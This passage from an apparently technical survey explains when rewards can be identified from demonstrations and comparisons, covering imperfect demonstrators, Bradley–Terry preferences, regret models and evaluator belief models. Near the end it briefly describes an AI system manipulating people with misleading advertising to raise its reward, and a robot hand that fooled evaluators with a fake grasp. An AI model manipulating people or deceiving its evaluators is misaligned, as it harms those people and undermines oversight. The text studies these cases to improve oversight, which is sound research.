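A perfect demonstrator shows only which action is best, while an imperfect one also shows how much better it is, because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The learner can infer this difference only if it knows how the mistakes arise. Doubling both the demonstrator's temperature λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so a learner that doesn't know λ can't recover the size of the rewards. Recovering the rewards is harder still when the learner doesn't know how the demonstrator plans.

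How precisely a learner can recover rewards also depends on the form of the demonstrator's randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two demonstrators who choose between actions worth 0 and 2. The first maximises reward plus entropy and takes the worse action 12% of the time, from which a learner can recover the gap of 2 exactly. The second maximises reward minus a penalty on the sum of the squared action probabilities. This penalty also encourages mixing, but it is too weak here to stop the demonstrator from always taking the better action. Any gap of 1 or more would produce the same behaviour, so a learner cannot recover the exact gap.

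A safety constraint can also hide the size of the reward gap between two actions. In another of their examples, the true gap is 2, and an entropy-maximising demonstrator would take the better action 88% of the time if a constraint did not cap it at 75%. The demonstrator therefore takes it 75% of the time, as it would for any gap of at least log 3 ≈ 1.1. A learner who overlooked the constraint would infer a gap of log 3. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that identifiability up to potential shaping comes from entropy regularisation and can fail without it or when a safety constraint binds.

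### Different discount rates and environments

A second demonstrator with the same reward function can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Take two imperfect pharmacists with λ = 1, one with γ = 0.8 and the other with γ = 0.3. For each of them, the logarithm of the odds of asking over quoting the label is

r(ask) + γ·r(dose) − r(label).

This comes to 1 for the first pharmacist and −0.25 for the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.5 × r(dose) = 1.25, so the dose is worth 2.5. Asking must then be worth 1 less than quoting the label, which is also correct. Neither pharmacist's behaviour alone would have been enough to determine these values.

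Cao and colleagues generalise this argument. Their formula gives the reward in terms of a policy and an unknown value function. If two maximum-entropy demonstrators share a reward function, the two versions of the formula must agree:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The policies are known, so these are linear equations in v₁ and v₂, with one equation for each state and action. Adding a constant to every reward always gives another solution. Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems "value-distinguishing" if

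w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for all s and a

forces w₁ or w₂ to be constant. In that case the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, provided any reward function fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent reading, in which no non-trivial pair of potentials may change the reward in the same way in both settings.

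Demonstrations from different environments can help distinguish between reward functions, just as demonstrations with different discount rates can. Either a reward of 2.5 for the dose or a reward of 2 for asking could explain the first pharmacist's behaviour. If only half of parents come back, asking has an expected return of 1 under the first explanation and 2 under the second, so a pharmacist's choice in that setting would show which is right.

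However, this argument relies on the reward depending only on the state and action. Suppose a reward function gives 2 for asking, but only when the parent comes back. Its expected return also falls to 1, so the ambiguity reappears. General potential shaping, which allows the reward to depend on the next state, preserves behaviour under every transition rule with the same discount rate γ. Adding environments therefore cannot remove the ambiguity unless γ also changes.

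The condition of Cao and colleagues is hard to check as stated. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) reduce it to computing the rank of a matrix of the equations' coefficients. They prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations, and there are 2n unknowns. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. Two discount rates in the same environment are enough only if the actions move the system in sufficiently different ways. If every action led to the same next states, the future would have no bearing on which action to choose, so the discount rate would not affect behaviour.

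Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrators are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. For example, a bonus for sunny days doesn't change anyone's decisions if no one can affect the weather. This ambiguity is harmless until an agent enters an environment where it can influence the variable.

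A reward function can be good enough for a new environment without being identified. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward function compatible with two demonstrators works in a third environment if and only if observing a demonstrator there would add no information about the reward. They tested this in a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent. Demonstrators facing different winds never identified the reward, but a fifth demonstrator added no information after the first four, and a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal under a new wind pattern.

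Knowing the form of the reward can also help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, two demonstrators gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same two demonstrators were enough to identify it exactly.

Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from real data. If the two pharmacists had discount rates of 0.80 and 0.79, an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds would become an error of 1 in the value of the dose. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies cause only small errors in the reward.

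How much demonstrations reveal about a reward function also depends on the environment they come from. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Feedback from the first layout leaves a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than feedback from the second. A reward learned in the first layout transfers to both, but teaching only in the second leaves ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

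A single demonstrator with a deadline can supply some of this variety, because its policy changes as time runs out. Cao and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator reveals the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the demonstrator could be in any state at the last step, and different sequences of actions divide the time among the states in enough different ways. If the reward can change from step to step, the ambiguity grows to one free number per state and time step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this case by seeking a reward function that is sparse or has a simple matrix structure.

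One ordinary demonstrator may be enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. An exception is a system that always alternates between two groups of states, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every reward in the first group and subtracting 10 from every reward in the second does not change the agent's decisions, for the same reason that the loop between A and B added nothing.

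### Keeping every compatible reward function

The worst-case choice that Lazzati and Metelli recommend requires the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that fits the demonstrations.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a set of reward functions from several imperfect demonstrators without modelling their mistakes. Each demonstrator has a declared limit, ε, on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The set contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. To make the limits comparable, Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, and measure returns as discounted averages per step.

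Each new demonstrator adds constraints, so the set of feasible reward functions can shrink but never grow. It certainly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a share α of their time on state–action pairs that nobody has tried before, and their limit on lost reward is below α divided by the number of pairs already tried. The set previously included a reward function that divides all the reward equally among the pairs already tried. The earlier demonstrators lose nothing under this function, but the new demonstrator loses more than their limit, which rules it out.

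Kim and colleagues also ask whether the truly best policy is optimal under the surviving reward functions. One of their bounds is tight when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like that policy and has a small limit. A second guarantee needs no near-optimal demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator has a limit of 0.30 and trails the best policy by 0.28 under some reward function that makes that policy optimal. A wrong reward function is ruled out if, under it, the best policy falls more than 0.02 short of optimal and the demonstrator trails the best policy by more than 0.28, because the demonstrator's total shortfall then exceeds 0.30. If the demonstrators are varied enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward function this way, the best policy is nearly optimal under all those that remain.

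These guarantees depend on well-chosen limits, because a limit set too low can exclude the true reward function and one set too high excludes very little. The guarantees ensure that the best policy ranks near the top under every remaining reward function, but bad policies can rank there too. A constant reward, for example, is never excluded. Kim and colleagues therefore need a further rule for choosing a reward function from the set before they can train a policy on it.

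## What comparisons reveal about a reward function

Comparisons can inform a learner about behaviour that no demonstrator would show, because people can judge replies they would never give. As with demonstrations, the learner has to know how people's choices depend on the true reward. Suppose at first that people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited.

### Scores for single responses

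The share of people who prefer one response to another gives the gap between the two responses' scores, so the learner can add gaps to find the difference between responses that nobody has compared directly. If 73% of people prefer asking for the child's weight to quoting the label, and 73% prefer quoting the label to declining, each gap is 1, so asking must score 2 more than declining.

In a comparison graph, each response is a point, and a line joins two points if people have compared those responses. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of points, the comparisons determine the gap in score between any two responses but not the overall level of the scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores matching the data exist if and only if the gaps around every closed loop add up to zero, and that the scores are then unique up to a constant.

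Developers usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own graph and its own free constant. The constant matters only when developers compare scores across prompts. For example, a chatbot might pass a question to a human whenever its best reply scores below 0, but the comparisons don't justify choosing 0 over any other threshold.

A disconnected graph within one prompt is more serious. Suppose the chatbot has a fourth reply, referring the parent to a pharmacist, and contractors compare asking only with quoting the label, and referring only with declining. If 73% prefer asking to quoting the label and 73% prefer referring to declining, both gaps are fixed at 1, but the scores for referring and declining can still rise or fall together by any amount. Four of the 24 possible rankings remain, and either asking or referring could be best. Also comparing asking with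 referring would fix every gap. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same problem in datasets that compare items only within one domain, such as poems with poems, which leaves no basis for comparing scores across domains.

Finite data add a further requirement, which Ford proved in 1957. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) states it as strong connectivity. However we divide the responses into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. If no contractor ever preferred declining, the best-fitting score for declining would be minus infinity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every response has some chance of winning each of its comparisons, so enough data will remove this problem in a connected graph.

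Han and colleagues also show how precisely a finite set of comparisons determines a gap. They treat the graph as an electrical network in which every comparison is a resistor. The error in the gap between two responses has one term that grows roughly with the square root of the resistance between them, and another that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Long chains of comparisons have high resistance, and parallel chains reduce it. If only ten comparisons link two groups of responses, the standard error of the gap between any response in one group and any response in the other is at least about 0.63, however many comparisons there are within each group.

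A reward model for language uses one network to score every prompt and response, rather than learning a separate score for each response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory therefore doesn't apply directly. For a linear model r = η·φ, Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the directions of η that affect differences in reward. If a feature, such as the language of the prompt, has the same value for both responses in every comparison, the comparisons don't determine its weight. Shared weights also let comparisons of poems affect the scores for code, but this assumes that a feature is worth the same in both.

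### Comparing trajectories

In tasks with several steps, people can compare whole trajectories or fragments, which are finite stretches of a trajectory. Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of each kind determine about the reward function. When choices are noisy, the probability that a person prefers the first item to the second is σ((G₁ − G₂)/λ), where G₁ and G₂ are their returns and the learner knows λ. When choices are noiseless, people always choose the item with the higher return. People can also compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over whole trajectories, and they choose the lottery with the higher expected return.

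| Data | What unlimited data leave free |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for steps that cannot occur |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for steps the agent can never visit |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rewards for steps that cannot occur; the scale of the rewards; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
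| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, the scale of the rewards, and rewards for steps the agent can never visit; the exact set is unknown |
| Choices between lotteries | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; the scale of the rewards; rewards for steps the agent can never visit |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the whole reward function, including its level, because fragments can have any length, even zero. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so if λ = 1 and 92% of people prefer seeing the chatbot give the exact dose to seeing nothing happen, the reward for giving the dose must be about 2.5. Repeating this comparison for every possible step gives the reward for each one.

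Comparisons of whole trajectories can't isolate the reward for a single step. If every starting state has the same potential, potential shaping changes all returns by the same amount, so it doesn't change any comparison. Comparing complete conversations therefore can't show whether the chatbot earns 2 for asking or 2.5 for the dose that follows.

Comparisons can show how an action's reward depends on its outcome, which demonstrations cannot. In the earlier example, a reward function that gave asking +1 if the parent came back and −1 if not led to the same demonstrations as one that gave 0 either way. If two conversations differ only in whether the parent came back, 88% of people with the first reward function would prefer the one in which the parent did, while people with the second would split evenly. This difference matters when a learned reward is used in a new environment. Skalse and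 colleagues prove that if a data source cannot distinguish reward functions that give an action the same average reward but divide it differently among outcomes, it places no constraint on that average once the outcome probabilities change.

### Order and size

In the table, noisy comparisons leave less of the reward function undetermined than noiseless ones do. As with imperfect demonstrators, noisy choices reveal how much better one item is than another (cardinal information), while noiseless choices reveal only which is better (ordinal information). For example, suppose λ = 1 and three trajectories have returns of either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3.

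| | Returns 0, 1, 3 | Returns 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless order | Best, middle, worst | Best, middle, worst |
| People who prefer the middle to the worst | 73% | 88% |
| People who prefer the best to the middle | 88% | 73% |
| Sure middle outcome or even gamble on the extremes | Gamble (1.5 against 1) | Middle (1.5 against 2) |

Noiseless comparisons can't distinguish the two sets of returns, no matter how many people make them. Yet an agent choosing between an action that always leads to the middle trajectory and one that leads to either extreme with equal probability should choose differently in the two cases. Skalse and colleagues conclude that ordinal information is not enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance. If every action has only one possible outcome, the order of whole trajectories from a given start is enough, because the best policy produces the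 highest-ranked one.

Lottery questions provide cardinal information even when the answers contain no noise. Suppose a person can take the middle trajectory for certain or a gamble that gives the best with probability q and the worst otherwise. They are indifferent at q = 1/3 if the middle return is 1 and at q = 2/3 if it is 2. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used such choices in the 1940s to define a numerical utility. The choices determine the ratios between gaps in return but not the scale of the gaps, since doubling every return leaves the choices unchanged. Noisy comparisons also determine the scale, but only because the learner knows λ.

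Noiseless comparisons of fragments can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards too. In one of the environments that Skalse and colleagues construct, two actions earn 1 and 1 + γ. One step of the better action is worth the same as two steps of the other, and this tie fixes the ratio of the rewards. If only one step in an environment has a nonzero reward, no such tie arises, and any positive reward for that step gives the same order of fragments.

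### When the assumed noise is wrong

All this cardinal information comes from an assumption about how people make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, if people chose the worse trajectory 10% of the time however much worse it was, they would choose the better one 90% of the time in every comparison, and these frequencies would reveal only the order of the trajectories.

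The exact curve matters less than whether the same curve applies to every pair. Suppose the learner knows only that larger gaps in return produce more agreement. If people agree more often about the best and middle trajectories than about the middle and worst, the middle one must be worth less than halfway between the other two, so an even gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one. This rule gives the right answer for both sets of returns in the table, without any formula for the noise.

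The assumed formula for choice probabilities matters for uneven gambles, but a slightly wrong one may do little harm. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3, and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, not a logistic distribution. People then prefer the middle trajectory to the worst 84.1% of the time and the best to the middle 97.7% of the time. A learner that applied the Bradley–Terry formula to these frequencies would place the middle trajectory 31% of the way from worst to best, instead of the true 33%.

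Large gaps in reward are harder to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse item about once in 150 comparisons at a gap of 5 and once in 22,000 at a gap of 10. A contractor who clicks at random 1% of the time would obscure this difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of one response that corrects a spelling mistake and another that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the model would treat the improvements as equally important. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to calculate a frequency.

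The objection is strongest when some pairs are harder to judge than others. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a personal noise level, but note that one person may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. Xing goes further and lets attention vary with each pair, so that

log-odds of choosing i over j = β_ij · (r_i − r_j).

Here β_ij measures how much of the true difference people notice. If people split evenly between two replies, the replies could be equally good, or one could contain an error nobody spotted.

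Without knowing the values of β_ij, the learner can recover only the order of the returns. Returns of 0, 1 and 3 with equal attention produce log-odds of 1 for the middle over the worst, 2 for the best over the middle, and 3 for the best over the worst. Returns of 0, 2 and 3 produce the same log-odds if β_ij is 0.5, 2 and 1 for those pairs. Xing proves that any rewards in the right order can fit the data in this way. If people also have biases that vary from pair to pair, rewards in any order can fit.

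Uneven attention can reverse a learned ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a majority picks the better response in every pair. About 60% of people prefer A to B, and about 60% prefer A to C, but 88% prefer B to C because the flaw in C is easier to notice next to B. If people compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, and more data will not correct the error.

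Developers can detect this failure because the gaps around the loop don't add up to zero. Xing applied the same test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, using 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models. The part of the pattern that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the weighted variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The departure is probably real but small, and pooling people and prompts could also have caused it. Scores can pass this test without measuring the true reward. If everyone gives a bonus to familiar formatting, the gaps still add up to zero, and the bonus becomes part of the learned reward.

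Comparison frequencies contain information about the size of differences in reward, but that information is reliable only to the extent that the pairs are equally easy to judge. Pairs that involve subtle errors are the least likely to meet this condition, and those errors often matter most for safety.

Another option is to ask people directly how much the difference between two responses matters. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people per item how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the corresponding choices, so the amounts contain consistent information that the trained model could not get from choices. They may not measure the true reward, however, since the test used the same kind of answer as the training, and nobody actually paid.

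Knowing how much better one response is than another matters most when improving one answer makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum compare a language model that fixes a critical medical error on one prompt with a model that improves the style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though the medical correction is worth far more. They prove that no algorithm given only which response is better can always choose the best available language model.

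### Preferences based on regret

All these results assume that people judge a fragment by the rewards it contains. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a fragment starts and ends. They propose that people judge it by its regret, the sum over its steps of

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the best return available from state s and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. An optimal step has zero regret.

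The summed-reward and regret models can predict opposite choices. In the two-step chatbot with γ = 0.8, asking for the child's weight earns 0 immediately and quoting the label earns 1. If people see only that first step, the summed-reward model predicts that 27% will prefer asking. But asking has a regret of 0 and quoting the label has a regret of 1, so the regret model predicts that 73% will prefer asking.

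Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited preferences over all pairs of fragments of a given length always lead to a reward function and discount rate with the same optimal policies as the true ones. This must hold for every fragment length and environment. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise. The fragments that people rank highest are exactly those with zero regret, so they contain all the optimal actions and no others. Because fragments can start in any state, these actions determine every optimal policy.

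The summed-reward model fails in three situations:

- **Noiseless preferences.** Gambles like the one above cause this failure, but it can also occur without chance. Suppose quitting a task costs 2 and finishing it takes two steps, which cost either 0.5 or 1.5 each. People who compare single steps prefer a step of work to quitting in both cases, yet finishing costs 1 in total if the steps are cheap and 3 if they are expensive.
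- **Episodes of varying length.** Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, as it did in the two-step chatbot. But the returns of equally long fragments all change by the same amount, so no preference between them reveals it.
- **Single steps with an unknown discount rate.** Comparisons of single steps can reveal every reward in the chatbot example but not γ, and the best reply is to ask if γ = 0.8 and to quote the label if γ = 0.3.

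These failures don't contradict the theorem by Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the rewards for all possible steps. The theorem assumes noise of a known form, fragments of different lengths and a known discount rate, which together rule out all three failures.

The regret model's guarantee is also narrower because it covers only the optimal policies in one environment. Regret depends on the reward only through the difference between Q* and V*, and Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and redistribution leave this difference unchanged. Comparisons based on regret therefore have the same ambiguity as demonstrations and provide less information than comparisons of returns about how to act in a new environment. They also require people to recognise good decisions, which is difficult in unfamiliar tasks.

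To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards shown as dollar amounts. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Even among comparisons with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer fragments that left the van in a better position.

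Knox and colleagues then used the preferences to learn reward functions and trained a policy on each. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. However, the researchers had collected some of the preferences specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those it did worse than a random policy. The regret model also did better in simulations on 100 random grids, where each model learned from preferences it had generated itself. But all these tasks were small, and calculating regret requires estimating the best policy for every candidate reward function, which takes a lot of computation in larger tasks.

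A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), considers what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward. The learner then treats each step's negative regret as its reward. In the chatbot example, it could assign 0 to asking, −1 to quoting the label, −2 to declining and 0 to giving the exact dose. An agent trained on these numbers would still ask, but a developer who read them as rewards would wrongly conclude that giving the exact dose is worth nothing. The paper argues that people rarely judge fragments by summed reward alone, though it accepts that regret doesn't describe all human preferences either.

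*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing the interface so that people's choices fit a preference model the developers have already selected. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, using a method that, like Direct Preference Optimization, has an exact formula for the policy. However, Knox and colleagues show that the original regret model makes the same predictions as summed reward when fragments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Complete replies to a single prompt meet these conditions, so the choice between the two models matters more when people judge part of a longer task, such as a few steps of an agent's work.

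## Inferring rewards from people whose reasoning and beliefs are unknown

The results so far assume that the learner knows how people turn rewards into actions or choices. Nobody knows this for real people, who forget things, plan badly and repeat the same mistakes. So the learner has to work out both what a person values and how the person acts on those values from the same behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

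*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function. The planner p is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the learner already knows π and the environment perfectly, so more data would not help it infer R.

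It comes from the number of compatible pairs. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores its input and returns π, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. All of these pairs explain a pharmacist who always asks for the child's weight:

| Planner | Scores (ask, label, decline) | What a chatbot maximising these scores would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score | 2, 1, 0 | Ask |
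| Picks the highest score | 1, 0, 0 | Ask |
| Picks the lowest score | −2, −1, 0 | Decline |
| Asks whatever the scores are | 0, 0, 0 | Anything |
| Asks whatever the scores are | 0, 2, 1 | Quote the label |

Scores of 1, 0 and 0 reward the pharmacist for exactly what they already do. A reward like this exists for every policy, and if we assume the person plans perfectly, it makes every mistake look deliberate. For example, a pharmacist who kept forgetting to ask would seem to want to forget.

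The planner that picks the lowest score is anti-rational. More generally, for any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) always produces the same behaviour as (p, R).

The evidence that narrowed down the reward earlier can't rule out this reversal. An imperfect pharmacist's mistakes showed how far apart the scores were, but someone with the opposite scores who favours low ones in the same proportions makes the same mistakes equally often. Data from other environments can't separate the two pairs, because both predict the same behaviour in every environment. Comparisons can't separate them either, since reversing both the scores and the Bradley–Terry formula leaves every choice probability unchanged.

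The reversal also limits what a cautious learner can guarantee. A policy's regret under R is the gap between the best possible return and its own, and its regret under −R is the gap between its own return and the worst possible under R. The two add up to the whole range from best to worst, so one of them must be at least half the range. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. A chatbot that always asks has no regret if the scores are 2, 1 and 0, but a regret of 2 if they are −2, −1 and 0. If it tosses a coin between asking and declining, its regret is 1 on average in both cases, which is the lowest any policy can guarantee.

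### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

An obvious objection is that anti-rational planners are contrived, and that a learner should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue as follows:

1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for π with one more instruction, "apply p to R". No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
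2. A program for π needs only a few more lines to generate a planner that always returns π, together with a reward of zero. A few lines also give a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore among the simplest.
3. A program for the true pair needs only two minus signs to generate its reversal, so the true reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

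The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language in which the steps above are short. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. The true pair has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. If the conjecture is false, the true pair is still only about as simple as the degenerate ones, and the reversed pair is a problem either way.

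Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes both solutions, but a mixture that uses one in some states and the other elsewhere can still meet the requirement.

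### What extra assumptions cost

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about one another's motives, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Even the weak assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the anti-rational planner. But a learner that makes this assumption will conclude that someone with a gambling addiction values losing money at the casino, and the person's behaviour may not reveal the error.

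Developers also have to decide whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answers to a well-known choice problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want to win the money, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and these two rewards are exact opposites. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expected to win, so she wants the money, but if she judged them from Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose, so she wants Bob to win. We could tell which reward she has from her algorithm if we knew which of its variables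 stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner, but the variables in a brain aren't labeled.

The choice of pair also matters for manipulation. Suppose an AI system uses misleading advertisements to get people to buy a product. Their purchases could mean that they now want the product, or that their wants are unchanged and the system has overridden their planning. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the system gives even a small probability to the first explanation, making people pursue something easy to obtain may raise its expected reward.

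### Learning from people whose rewards are known

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) replaces assumptions about the planner with data. For each of many tasks, the training set pairs people's behaviour with states whose rewards are known. One network compresses the behaviour into a short list of numbers that describes the task, and a second uses this list to predict the reward of a given state. Once trained to reduce the squared error of these predictions, the networks can infer rewards from behaviour in a task whose rewards are unknown.

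The method doesn't model how people plan, so it can use clumsy attempts or even gestures, such as pointing at an object. It scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of irrational behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks, where it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. In 2019, Shah and colleagues had used similar data to learn a model of how people plan, then searched for a reward that explained new behaviour, but their method has only worked in environments small enough to list every state.

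Known rewards avoid the impossibility result because the learner has the planner's inputs as well as its outputs. The training tasks rule out an anti-rational explanation, since people who earn a reward for reaching a target move towards it.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predictions are as good as the behaviour permits. This guarantee is weaker than identifiability. If people behave identically but half of them give a state a reward of 1 and the other half give it −1, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, which is wrong for everyone.

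The guarantee also requires that people behave the same way in training and in use. Researchers often know the reward during training because they set the task. They therefore assume that participants adopt the assigned goal, and that people pursue their own goals with the same habits and mistakes. Both assumptions are hardest to check for values that nobody can write down, which are the main reason to learn a reward.

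### Evaluators who misjudge what happened

People who judge an AI system's behaviour may reason well and still give misleading feedback because they are wrong about what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from OpenAI, in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes appeared to have grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so the evaluators rewarded the wrong behaviour.

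Lang and Forré propose to credit feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. Their model has four parts:

- **Features** are the properties of a trajectory that the evaluator cares about. The evaluator's reward r gives each feature a value.
- **Actual features** are the strengths with which the features occur in each trajectory. They form the rows of a matrix Λ, so the true returns are Λr.
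- **Believed features** are the strengths that the evaluator perceives in each observation, such as a video clip. They form the rows of a matrix E, so the feedback is Er.
- **Valid rewards** are the set V of reward vectors that prior knowledge allows.

The learner knows both matrices, V, and the feedback, but not r. In their main results, Lang and Forré assume that evaluators can report their feedback as numbers.

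For the robot hand, let the features be "the hand grasps the ball" and "the hand is only in front of the ball", and let the true reward be r = (1, 0). The front camera shows one clip of each. With semicolons between the rows,

Λ = [1 0; 0 1] and E = [1 0; 1 0].

The true returns are Λr = (1, 0), but the evaluator believes both clips show a grasp, so the feedback is Er = (1, 1). A learner that ignores the evaluator's beliefs treats this feedback as the true returns. It solves Λr = (1, 1) and gets r = (1, 1), which gives a fake grasp the same reward as a real one.

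A learner that knows E solves Er = (1, 1) instead. Both rows give the same equation, r₁ = 1, so r₂ can be anything. This learner avoids the first learner's mistake but cannot determine what a fake grasp is worth.

In general, two rewards produce the same feedback when their difference v satisfies Ev = 0. The set of all such v is the kernel of E. Adding v to the reward changes the returns by Λv, so the ambiguity that remains in the return is

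Λ(ker E ∩ V).

Here the kernel consists of all vectors (0, t), and Λ(0, t) = (0, t), so the return of the fake grasp could be off by any amount t.

### Completeness

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if this ambiguity is zero, meaning that any change to the reward that doesn't change the feedback doesn't change the returns either. If every reward vector is valid, a model is complete exactly when each trajectory's actual features are a weighted sum of the believed features of some observations. The front camera fails this test because no multiple of (1, 0) equals (0, 1).

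Showing the fake grasp from the side as well adds a row to the matrix:

E = [1 0; 1 0; 0 1].

From the side, the evaluator sees that the hand isn't holding the ball and gives a score of 0. The feedback is now (1, 1, 0), and the only solution is r = (1, 0). The evaluator still misjudges the front view, but the learner can recover the true reward.

The same reasoning applies to evaluators who see everything but fail to understand it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer misses a security vulnerability in some code. If no other sample contains a vulnerability that the reviewer notices, the feedback is consistent with a reward that favours vulnerabilities. One noticed vulnerability is enough to remove this ambiguity. Completeness is therefore a much weaker requirement than an evaluator who is always right, but for every harmful feature that can occur, the evaluator must at least sometimes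 think it is present.

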